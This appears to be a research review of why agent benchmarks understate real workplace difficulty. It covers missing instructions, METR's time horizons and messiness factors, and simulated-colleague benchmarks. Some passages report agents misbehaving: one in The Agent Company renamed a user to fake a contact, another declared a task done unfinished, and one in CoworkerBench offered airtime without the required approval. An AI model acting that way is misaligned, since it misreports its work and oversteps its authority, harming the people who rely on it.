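| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

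The drops are large partly because of how Pu and colleagues chose tasks and variants. They kept only tasks that the first three models could all solve, so those models score 100% on the full instructions. In half of the variants they chose for this benchmark, agents had always failed without the missing information. The table therefore doesn't show how much a typical omission lowers scores.

With two pieces of information missing, asking questions won back only between half and two thirds of what each model had lost, even though the simulated user had the original instructions and the missing facts. The user answered only questions about the missing pieces and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgment, so the agent could also tell from the replies which questions mattered. A busy manager would probably be less helpful. Timing could matter too, since a question is less useful after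 an hour of work on the wrong file than at the start. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask, the major benchmarks of long tasks don't vary the timing of questions.

Pu and colleagues found that vague wording can be harder for agents than a complete gap. Given a phrase like "the file", agents often make a confident wrong assumption, whereas they may notice that something is missing if the phrase isn't there at all. This seems to conflict with AM-Bench, where missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. Part of the explanation is that nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth by calculating, for each run,

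estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the same agent's average success on the fully specified version. An agent that asked thus gets the result it would probably have had with complete instructions. On this estimate, success with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6% and overtakes success with an ambiguous goal, which rises only from 25.0% to 31.6%. Agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing. The estimates for missing context and missing constraints stay below those for the ambiguous versions.

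How often an agent asks questions also depends on the harness. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and in 11% of runs in another harness, OpenCode. They suspect the difference comes from whether the harness has an explicit tool for asking the user. But they attribute the tendency to ask mainly to the model, because within OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%. Huang and colleagues found more variation between harnesses than between models, mostly because agents asked far more often in NullClaw than in the other three harnesses. A benchmark that runs every model in a single harness can't show how readily a model would ask in a different product.

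### Software issues and short requests

Many software benchmarks use real requests, but the ones they include can still be clearer than usual. SWE-bench, for example, gives agents issues that people filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code, but its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, contains only the clearer issues. According to *UTBoost* (2025), OpenAI had 93 professional developers check the tasks for well-specified descriptions and suitable tests, and then released a subset of 500.

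Pu and colleagues restored some vagueness to a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, by deleting parts of its issues. They kept 100 variants of tasks that agents could solve with the full text. Agents always failed 31 of these variants, had mixed results on 34, and reliably worked out the missing part in 35. In coding tasks, agents can often infer what the request leaves out from the surrounding program.

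An issue with a piece missing may still describe the fault in detail, while a developer might just type "login is timing out again, can you fix it" to a coding agent. That request leaves out nearly everything, but the developer is there to answer questions, and recent changes to the code may show what "again" refers to, so agents could find it harder or easier than the shortened issue. A direct test would give agents the original issue and a one-line version of it, with the same code and tests, and let them ask questions in both cases.

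### Files the agent should ignore

Removing directions to the right file has little effect if there is only one file to open. In APEX-Agents, the agent gets a clear request and the many files left over from an acted-out client project. It has to work out which few files matter.

Results from AM-Bench suggest that clutter matters most when the request is vague. Huang and colleagues added tools that offer plausible but wrong sources. In one pairing of model and harness, GLM-5.3 in Codex, the agent used these tools in 1% of runs with full instructions and 75% of runs with ambiguous context. It still finished the task in about half of the ambiguous runs where it used them, so consulting a wrong source often slowed the agent without stopping it.

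Clutter created for a test probably differs from clutter that builds up over time, and it could make a task easier or harder than the real one. The APEX-Agents files come from a few days of work by people who knew they were building a benchmark. They are likely to be more consistent than a shared drive to which dozens of employees have added files for years, and the experts who wrote the tasks made sure that the answer was there. AM-Bench's wrong sources could make its tasks harder than real ones, because Huang and colleagues designed them to mislead the agent. On a real drive, most irrelevant files are obviously irrelevant, and the dangerous one may be an old copy of the policy that nobody remembers.

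### The case for full specification

Developers have good reason to write complete instructions, because a grader can't fairly fail an agent for missing an unstated requirement. Bercovich (2026) makes this argument in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, drawing on experience reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. An agent that follows the instructions should pass the tests. Bercovich warns that task writers easily break this rule without noticing, because they know the answer. For example, someone writing an invoice-processing task knows which typos are in the data and may write a solution that happens to catch them, when an equally sensible method would not.

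Unstated requirements also favor models that saw the problems in training. OpenAI found that such models were more likely to solve SWE-bench Verified problems, because they had extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. A model that hadn't seen the problems could write a reasonable fix and still fail.

Complete instructions can be short and still leave the work difficult. In one of Bercovich's tasks, the agent has to install Windows XP in a virtual machine and leave it running at the login screen. The instructions are only a few short paragraphs, but the agent has to work out how to build an installation disk that suppresses every prompt for user input. Bercovich objects to instructions that list the steps instead of describing the result, and thinks each extra word could introduce an ambiguity or a detail that the tests don't check. By this standard, GDPval's prompts did not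 need the advice on approach that Patwardhan and colleagues removed.

The fairness argument also applies only to requirements that the agent cannot discover. Developers can leave the expense policy out of the instructions if it is in a folder the agent can search, as in the harder expense task in WorkArena++. They can check that such a task is fair by asking, as Bercovich does of reference solutions, whether the solution finds the problem by investigating or jumps straight to an answer that only the author could know. A reference solution for the expense check would have to search for the policy, open it and confirm it is the current edition before changing any category.

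When the agent can get information only from a person, the test needs someone to supply it, like the simulated finance director in The Agent Company. Simulated people make a test more expensive and less repeatable, and the developer has to decide in advance what they know. But without them, a benchmark can't show whether an agent would have asked about the dinner or guessed.

Testing the same agents on both complete and incomplete requests, as Huang and colleagues did, shows how much the agents depend on the instructions, but not whether people would cope better. A bookkeeper who received the name of a file and no request would also have to ask, and might also pick the wrong dinner out of three. Giving professionals the same incomplete requests, files and chance to ask questions would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the agents and how much from the requests.

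## Messy conditions and knowledge of the workplace

Real work may be harder than a benchmark task even when the agent receives a complete request and every file it needs. A mistake may be impossible to undo, the situation may change halfway through, or nobody may have decided what a good result looks like. METR, the nonprofit that measures tasks by how long they take people, calls such features "messiness" and has tried to measure it in its own software tasks.

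*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon. It found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3.

They also listed five ways in which their 170 tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, no other agents take part, few tasks involve a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent acts on it. To see whether such differences matter, they expanded the list to 16 factors.

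### The 16 messiness factors

| Group | Factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A complete real-life task that nobody has simplified | Repairing a fault that a company actually had |
| Costly mistakes | A limited resource; no easy way back to the starting state; a real chance of an irreversible mistake | Every wrong guess counts permanently against the agent |
| Changing or hostile surroundings | An environment that changes on its own; effects whose cause is hard to identify; real-time coordination; opponents that exploit weaknesses | A computer system slows down now and then, and the agent can't tell whether its own changes are to blame |
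| Unclear success | Scoring that is not fully automatic; an incomplete description of the scoring; unstated requirements for a useful result; no means of checking an answer midway | A language model meets the stated accuracy target but takes a minute to write one token |
| New ground | An unusual constraint or property; information the agent has to gather; changes to the agent's own code or tools; lasting self-improvement | The agent has to probe an unfamiliar system to learn how it behaves |

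Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in the 104 tasks that take people about a minute or more. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16.

Some factors have strict definitions. The factor for irreversible mistakes applies only if a fairly weak worker in the field (at the 20th percentile, with no prior knowledge of the task) would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score during the first half of their working time. The factor for unstated requirements applies only if those requirements are checked during scoring. The ratings therefore take account of the grader, whereas GPT-5 assigned benchmark tasks to domains and skills without seeing it.

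By these definitions, the spreadsheet version of the expense check would score about 1, because the agent can't check its answers before submitting them. The employee's version would score about 7, because it is a complete real task, new transactions keep arriving, and the employee has to look for information. A manager also judges the result partly by unwritten standards, an auditor has to be able to use the entries, and the employee can't check the answers before submitting them either.

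Every factor counts equally, so a task with one overwhelming difficulty, such as an opponent who exploits every error, scores lower than a task with three minor ones.

### How messiness affected success

METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

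Agents did worse on messy tasks than the length of the tasks would predict. Each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, so three more factors would lower it by about 24 points on a task that takes people equally long. This estimate doesn't extend to writing a research paper, because nine more factors would lower the success rate by 73 points, which is impossible if agents start with a rate below 73%. Messiness accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in success that length left unexplained.

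Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model then tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. This is partly because messier tasks also tend to take people longer. Among tasks that take people under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half, so the best agents must have solved at least 40% of the short messy tasks.

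Kwa and colleagues warn that their list of messiness factors is somewhat biased against the models of the time, because they chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for those models. The scores may therefore exaggerate the effect of messiness in general and predict later models' performance less well.

A small experiment also shows that making a task messier can make it harder for people but easier for an agent. In the original task, the worker has to find a fact in "the AR report", which is somewhere in a set of folders. In the messier version, the files and folders have meaningless names, and the instructions don't mention the report. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. When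 the instructions didn't name the report, it searched more widely.

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data found even less of a pattern. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and marked about 25 features, such as whether the agent could check its score with little effort, whether it could recover from mistakes, and whether known methods were enough. The analyst then tested whether these features were related to how much better or worse four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did than a task's length predicted. Only whether known methods were enough had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. The confidence intervals were wide and all the tasks were software tasks that a program can score, so messiness may still matter a great deal elsewhere. But the result is a good reason not to apply the 8-point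 estimate from 2025 to current models.

### A gap in level and a gap in trend

If agents do worse on messy tasks but improve at them just as fast, there is a gap in level. If they also improve more slowly, there is a gap in trend. Suppose the best agent has a time horizon of 8 hours on tidy tasks, which doubles every six months, and 1 hour on messy tasks. The messy horizon might also double every six months, or it might take twelve:

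| | Now | In 18 months | In 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy tasks | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Messy tasks, same trend | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Messy tasks, slower trend | 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |

If the time horizon grows at the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones, agents always manage messy tasks of a given length 18 months after tidy tasks of that length, so a forecaster can add 18 months to the date for tidy tasks. If it grows at the slower rate on messy tasks, the delay grows to three years by the time the messy-task horizon reaches 8 hours, and continues to increase.

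Kwa and colleagues give a similar calculation for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A month of work is 167 hours, about eight doublings longer. At one doubling every 218 days, models would reach that horizon 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, they would reach it 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it another 4.8 years later. An error in the doubling time therefore affects a long-range forecast much more than an error in the current horizon. For a company that wants to know what it can delegate this month, only the current horizon matters.

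AI time horizons differ between fields in both length and growth rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compares nine benchmarks from different fields as of 2025. Time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software and reasoning.

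Agents made similar gains on the messier and tidier halves of METR's tasks, which suggests that messiness lowers their performance but doesn't slow their improvement. However, even the messier half was only slightly messy, and the gains are in percentage points, which don't translate directly into doubling times. METR acknowledged in the same comparison of fields that it didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in rate.

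### What the maintainers knew

How long a task takes also depends on how well the worker knows the workplace. Kwa and colleagues use the term "knowledge context" for information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and most outside experts don't have. For example, someone who maintains a piece of software may remember a similar fault from last year, know which file to open, and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

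To see how much this matters, METR took five recent issues from one of its code repositories and split one of them in two. The regular maintainers timed themselves fixing the issues. Outside contractors and three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) attempted some of the same issues. Maintainers scored the results as they would a colleague's work, from 0 for a fix that needed fundamental changes to 1 for one they could accept as it was.

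| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 minutes | not attempted | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | not attempted | 0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The smallest ratio, for issue 8, understates the gap because the contractor's fix scored only 0.25 and needed changes before anyone could use it. That issue's full description was a short title and one sentence saying that a statistical procedure doesn't reweight the runs, but this was enough for a maintainer who had worked on the analysis.

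The models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's formula shows why:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the agent's time horizon, t is how long the task takes a person, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR found an average β of about 0.6 on its tasks. With a horizon of 39 minutes, o1 should succeed on about 86% of 5-minute tasks and 32% of 93-minute tasks. Issue 11 mainly required simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and o1 scored 0 on it in all eight attempts.

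Six issues are too few to establish much more than this. Issue 1 took a contractor 81 minutes, which implies a success rate of about 35% for o1, yet o1 usually solved it. The contractors and the models also had difficulty for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques, and had to find out what a data program was or remind themselves how a statistical method worked. The models had this knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of the code. The relationship between contractors' times and models' success could therefore be partly a coincidence.

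Kwa and colleagues gave contractors four issues from SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark. Annotators had expected each issue to take less than 15 minutes for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

### Low-context and high-context work

The time a person needs for a task depends on what they already know. Low-context tasks include everything a qualified stranger needs, while high-context tasks also require knowledge that people learn on the job. Suppose a college's bookkeeping clerk knows that one laboratory always splits the cost of its dinners between two grants, and that a certain supplier's invoices arrive with last year's codes. The clerk might process a batch of paperwork in 15 minutes that would take a temporary worker two hours. A tester could therefore record the same batch as a 15-minute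 task or a two-hour task, depending on whom they timed.

METR advises readers of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. An agent with an eight-hour horizon could therefore replace a day of a newcomer's work about half the time, but not necessarily a day of an experienced employee's.

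Agents' time horizons could be much shorter if measured in maintainers' time instead of contractors' time. In December 2025, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. If maintainers needed only a fifth to an eighteenth of the contractors' time for such tasks, that horizon would be 16 to 58 minutes in maintainers' time. If the ratio stayed constant and horizons doubled every seven months, agents would reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later when measured in maintainers' time. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether the ratio from a handful of issues applies to METR's other tasks, which were designed to need little context.

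Agents may also acquire context. Kwa and colleagues forecast when agents will be able to do a month of work, a length they chose partly because new employees often become productive after about that long. An agent that can do a month of work might be able to spend the first part learning how the workplace operates, as a person would. A company could speed this up by letting the agent read old tickets and messages, although these probably leave out some of what employees know.

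### Time horizons in 2026

In a January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to correct common misreadings of the time horizon. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work on its own, since agents usually finish tasks much faster than people. Nor does it mean that a company can hand over every shorter task, because some work is only worth automating if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa writes that benchmark tasks differ from real work in requiring little context, being clearly defined and not being messy, among other ways. Every METR task is also self-contained, whereas projects that last months usually require collaboration.

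Kwa also explains that better tasks alone may not close the gap, because AI companies can train models on anything a program can grade. A tester's gradable tasks will therefore overestimate real performance unless they are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

The estimates have also become much less precise as the models have improved. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that this already looked much too low. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't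 reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

Messiness adds to this uncertainty. With so few tasks of any given length, an estimate depends heavily on the kinds of tasks included at that length, including how messy they are. METR (2026) estimates that this often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

METR's newest tasks are longer and more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results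 are the best evidence so far that current agents still do worse on work without a clear measure of success. A single round of results can't show whether they are also improving more slowly on such work.

### Which result should be the headline

Witkin argues that METR should have featured the messier half of its tasks most prominently, where no model passed 30%, because METR itself regards messiness as a feature of real work. METR's famous graph instead combines messy tasks with tidy ones and with 66 single steps that take people at most 30 seconds, such as choosing which file probably contains a password.

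In 2025, the messier half of the tasks was a better guide to which software projects to delegate, but it doesn't measure real work either. Its tasks had messiness scores of 8 or lower, were all graded automatically, and were longer on average than the rest. A 30% success rate on them could be too high for a job with a messiness score of 12 and too low for a short, tidy one.

The usual reply to Witkin is that the growth in the time horizon matters more than its exact value. METR made this argument in 2025, saying that even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still predict agents that could do days or weeks of software work within a decade. One commenter on Witkin's article also considers the exact values on the graph close to irrelevant if growth is exponential.

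Witkin answers that the errors may not be the same for all tasks. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes a stranger one minute, but might finish a stranger's eight-hour task in one hour. The long tasks would then be much shorter than they appear, and progress from short tasks to long ones would amount to fewer doublings. Witkin also objects that METR had only about three successful attempts per task, by people it recruited largely through its own network, and that it paid them by the hour. (They could earn bonuses for success and speed.)

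Kwa replies in the January note that the tasks span such a wide range of lengths, roughly a factor of 10,000, that even errors that vary with length would not change the doubling time much. This is partly right. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If experts were 18 times as fast on the longest tasks and no faster on the shortest, about 9 doublings would remain, and a doubling time of seven months would become ten. The dates in long-range forecasts would then move considerably later, but growth would still be exponential.

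*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several of these problems with METR's data, including failed attempts and the small number of people per task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger workers, which could affect the doubling time.

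The trend in agents' performance is therefore better supported than the level, but only for tasks like METR's. None of the tasks used to measure the trend scores 12 for messiness, so checking the human times more carefully can't show how fast agents are improving at work that messy.

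## Colleagues, approvals and changing circumstances

The agents in METR's tests work alone, so their tasks contain few of the difficulties that other people create, such as waiting for a manager's approval. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) calls this organizational difficulty, which a task has when doing it well depends on other people or on activities elsewhere in the organization. Technical difficulty is what remains once the worker has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act.

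Their main example is a human resources employee who, after a merger, has to determine the service dates of a group of employees. The calculation may be trivial, but the right answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. These sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and whom the employee contacts first matters because there is a deadline. If a developer turned this into a benchmark task by supplying the correct rule and a table of start dates, only the arithmetic would be left.

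The two kinds of difficulty can vary independently. An engineering problem with a complete specification may be extremely hard and involve nobody else. A nurse can easily give a routine dose of medication, but only after a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. The number of people involved matters less than how much they depend on each other. Twenty clerks who each code their own batch of receipts hardly need to coordinate, while two clerks correcting the same ledger do. (This resembles coordinative complexity in Wood's theory, with links between people as well as between acts.)

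### Six organizational conditions

Barres and colleagues draw on organization theory to distinguish six dimensions of organizational difficulty. All six describe the conditions around a task, not the ability of the agent. In the clerk's job, they might look like this:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other activities | The clerk can't reconcile a card account until the cardholder files an expense report |
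| Information | Who or what holds the necessary knowledge, and whether sources agree | Only the purchaser knows which project a dinner was for |
| Authority | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | A budget manager has to approve moving a purchase to a research grant |
| Timing | When and in what order things have to happen | The books close on Friday, and the purchaser is away until Thursday |
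| Incentives | Whether people want the same result, and what they gain or lose | A purchaser wants a family meal to count as client entertainment |
| Changing conditions | Whether circumstances shift while the work is under way | The company issues a new expense policy halfway through the check |

Most of the dimensions have several forms. Interdependence can be sequential, where one person's output is the next person's input, or reciprocal, where each person needs the other's output and both have to keep adjusting. Authority can be formal, which is the right to decide, or real, which is effective control of the decision and often comes from knowing the most about it. The head of a laboratory may sign for every purchase on a grant, while an administrator who knows the grant's rules decides in practice what is charged to it. An agent that consults only the organization chart would not ask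 the administrator.

### What the prominent benchmarks include

To find out how often benchmarks include these conditions, Barres and colleagues collected 522 prominent ones. They took every benchmark on two public indices, benchmark papers that leading AI conferences had singled out since 2023, and benchmarks that at least two of five major AI companies had reported for their flagship models. Claude Opus 5.5 then read the paper on each benchmark and coded it at three levels:

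- Developers *mention* a condition if they discuss it anywhere in the paper, even as a limitation.
- They *claim* it if they state that the benchmark's tasks, environment or grader include it.
- They *measure* it if they report a result that isolates it, such as a separate score, a comparison of versions with and without it, or an analysis that attributes failures to it.

For example, developers might mention authority by writing in their introduction that real purchases need a manager's approval. If they add a simulated manager who has to approve purchases, they claim to cover it. If they also report how often agents bought something without asking, they measure it. Without that figure, an agent that skips the approval may just fail the task, and nobody can tell why from the overall score.

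The developers of 60% of the benchmarks mention at least one condition, but only 23% claim one and 16% measure one. The claims break down as follows, with a second set of benchmarks for comparison:

| Condition claimed | Prominent benchmarks (522) | Organizational or game-based benchmarks (523) |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | 19 (4%) | 165 (32%) |
| Information | 66 (13%) | 272 (52%) |
| Authority | 27 (5%) | 86 (16%) |
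| Timing | 34 (7%) | 176 (34%) |
| Incentives | 44 (8%) | 194 (37%) |
| Changing conditions | 45 (9%) | 179 (34%) |
| At least one | 118 (23%) | 402 (77%) |

Even these counts overstate how well the benchmarks cover the conditions, because most claims involve a simple form of the condition. Of the 66 benchmarks that include information as a difficulty, 25 require the agent to reconcile conflicting sources, and only 4 include knowledge that colleagues hold. Authority is always formal and is most often a written policy. Only two of the 19 benchmarks with interdependence, The Agent Company and SWE-Lancer (a freelance programming benchmark), involve colleagues in an organization. GDPval and Remote Labor Index claim none of the six conditions.

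The share of benchmarks that claim at least one condition has risen from 1 of 49 published before 2023 to 42 of 129, or 33%, published in 2026. Barres and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the indices, which have lately emphasized benchmarks for agents.

The 23% is the share of prominent benchmarks on any subject that include organizational conditions, not the share of work benchmarks alone. The sample includes tests of mathematics and academic knowledge, where no one would expect such conditions. The share among benchmarks named after jobs could well be higher, and would be more useful to know.

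The 77% has the opposite problem. Barres and colleagues chose the second set because the titles and abstracts suggested a workplace, other people with roles and interests of their own, or a game, so a high share was likely. In 108 of the 165 benchmarks with interdependence, the agent depends on other players or agents in a game. It depends on colleagues in only 7. The comparison still shows that developers know how to build such conditions into a test.

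Coding papers instead of benchmarks also introduces errors. A task may contain an approval step that the paper never describes, or a paper may emphasize a condition that hardly affects the tasks. Claude had to support each code with a quotation, and a second run on 40 benchmarks agreed with the first on 94% of claims, but this shows only that the coding is consistent. The standard for counting a benchmark as measuring a condition is also loose. The Agent Company counts as measuring information because it says that low scores on tasks involving the chat program suggest poor communication skills. Those tasks can also require spreadsheets and websites, so the low scores may have other causes.

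Two of the four authors, Victor Barres and Aden Barton, work at Mercor, which sells expert-written tasks and released a benchmark of organizational difficulty in the same month. Barres also led the work on τ²-bench, which the survey uses as a good example. The paper discloses both connections. Neither makes the counts wrong, but someone without a stake in the results should repeat the coding.

### Guiding a customer through a repair

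In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent works in telephone support. It can look up and change a customer's account, but only the simulated customer can see the phone's status bar and change its settings. If the customer has no mobile data because airplane mode is on, the agent has to find this out by asking and then persuade the customer to turn airplane mode off. The grader checks whether the phone is working at the end. A program generated 2,285 such problems by combining simple faults, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

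To measure how much depending on the customer lowers success, the researchers also let the agent operate the phone itself. The faults and repairs stay the same, but the agent doesn't have to guide anyone. When it had to work through the customer, success was 18% lower for GPT-4.1 and 25% lower for o4-mini, apparently in percentage points. GPT-4.1 then solved 34% of the tasks and o4-mini solved 42%.

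Errors by the simulated customer may have caused some of the drop. Its error rate was 16%, including 6% for critical errors, and a customer who misreports what is on the screen can make a competent agent fail. These rates were still well below the 40% and 12% for the retail tasks in the earlier τ-bench. The researchers attribute the improvement to giving the customer a fixed set of tools with real effects on the phone, which left the customer's model less to make up. The agents they tested are also more than a year old, so the size of the drop probably doesn't apply to current ones.

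### A software firm with simulated staff

Employees depend on colleagues as well as customers, and The Agent Company (Xu et al.) gives the agent simulated colleagues to work with. Each has a name, a role, responsibilities and projects, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes their chat replies. The agent might have to ask a colleague for a missing fact, or notice that a colleague's order exceeds the budget and negotiate a smaller one.

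The developers divide each task into checkpoints, which can require an action, accurate data or contact with a colleague. In one software task, the agent has to copy a database program's code, build it and start it as a server, and a short script checks all three steps. Conversations are harder to check with a script, so in the tax form task a language model decides whether the agent asked the finance director the right questions.

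The best agent in the paper, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the 175 tasks in full, and an agent with the older GPT-4o completed 8.6%. They made some mistakes that few employees would make. One agent asked a colleague named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, and the agent considered the task finished without contacting Chen. Another agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to question, so it changed a different user's name to that person's name.

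Those results are from 2024 and 2025, and current agents may no longer make such mistakes. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reused The Agent Company's design for its own benchmark, judging it closer to real applications than the alternatives. But *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticizes The Agent Company for simulating only as much of a company as each task needs. The environment resets for every task, employees all have the same view of the company's data, and there is no history of past operations. An agent therefore can't learn from earlier decisions, as our clerk could from how last year's dinners were coded.

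### Full workdays in ORGWorld

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether an agent can keep several duties going at once. It simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Each day, the agent has routine duties and a project that spans departments. Only colleagues can complete the project's subtasks, so the agent has to request these subtasks in time and in the right order while new events change its priorities.

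An agent solves a workday only if it fulfills every duty and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%), while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. With so few days, Claude Fable 5.2's eight-day lead could partly be luck.

The all-or-nothing rule also makes modest differences in reliability look enormous. If a day consisted of *n* independent duties and an agent fulfilled each with probability *p*, its chance of solving the day would be

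chance of solving a workday = *p*ⁿ

If a day consisted of 20 independent duties, an agent that is 98% reliable on each would solve 67% of the days, and one that is 92% reliable would solve 19%. Real duties aren't independent, because one missed message can ruin several of them, but the example shows that a model scoring below 20% may still do most of the work correctly. Whether the strict rule is appropriate depends on supervision. Completing 19 duties out of 20 may be quite useful if a manager reviews the agent's work each evening, but if nobody does, the one bad entry or unauthorized payment stays in the books.

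### Correct work without permission

ORGWorld's published scores combine unfinished duties with prohibited actions. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) separates technical checks from organizational ones within the same workday. Mercor's benchmark has 100 tasks in 60 occupations, with simulated coworkers who can pressure the agent, withhold things from it or refuse.

In one task, the agent is a programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and kept the right people informed. But in two of its three attempts, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not yet approved. The advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, required this approval. In one of the two attempts, the agent then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received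 it.

Across all models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones. Their lowest organizational score was 61.3%, on checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. The three strongest configurations passed every technical check in 79% of their failed runs on tasks with both kinds of check. A benchmark that graded only the technical work would have counted that 79% as successes.

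The developers chose technically easy tasks and put the difficulty in the organizational work, so the gap between 92.8% and 69.7% doesn't show that agents are generally better at technical work than at organizational work. They also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. A benchmark of hard engineering problems with few organizational demands could produce the opposite gap.

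People find this kind of work hard too. When professionals took the agent's place on 27 of the tasks, the average agent beat them by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 points on organizational checks other than discretion. On discretion, the agent's lead was one point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison favors the agents because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. An employee who had been at the station for years would probably know without checking that offering airtime is up to the sales manager.

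*Harder Than the Task* claims that technical and organizational capability are distinct and that progress in one need not bring progress in the other. The CoworkerBench results support this only in part. Across nine models, the overall score has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index of general capability, where 1 is a perfect match. Keeping confidences is the exception. Across 15 models, the pass rate on those checks has a correlation of 0.30 with the index, compared with 0.87 for all the other checks. However, there are only 36 such checks, and human reviewers and the AI judge agree least on them. When agents reasoned more, their failures to do something required fell by 30%, while their failures to refrain from something forbidden fell by 10%. Most of the organizational skills in this test therefore seem to improve with general capability, but discretion may need separate attention.

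### Whether simulated colleagues behave like people

All of these results depend on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. Language models tend to answer promptly, politely and at length, whereas a real purchaser may ignore some messages and only partly answer others. *Position* (2026), a paper about predicting AI's effects on labor, warns that simulated people can reflect the quirks and biases of the underlying model instead of the population they represent. *Harder Than the Task*, by Barres and colleagues, calls it an open question whether simulated people are valid substitutes, and cites a 2026 study by Seshadri and colleagues which concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones.

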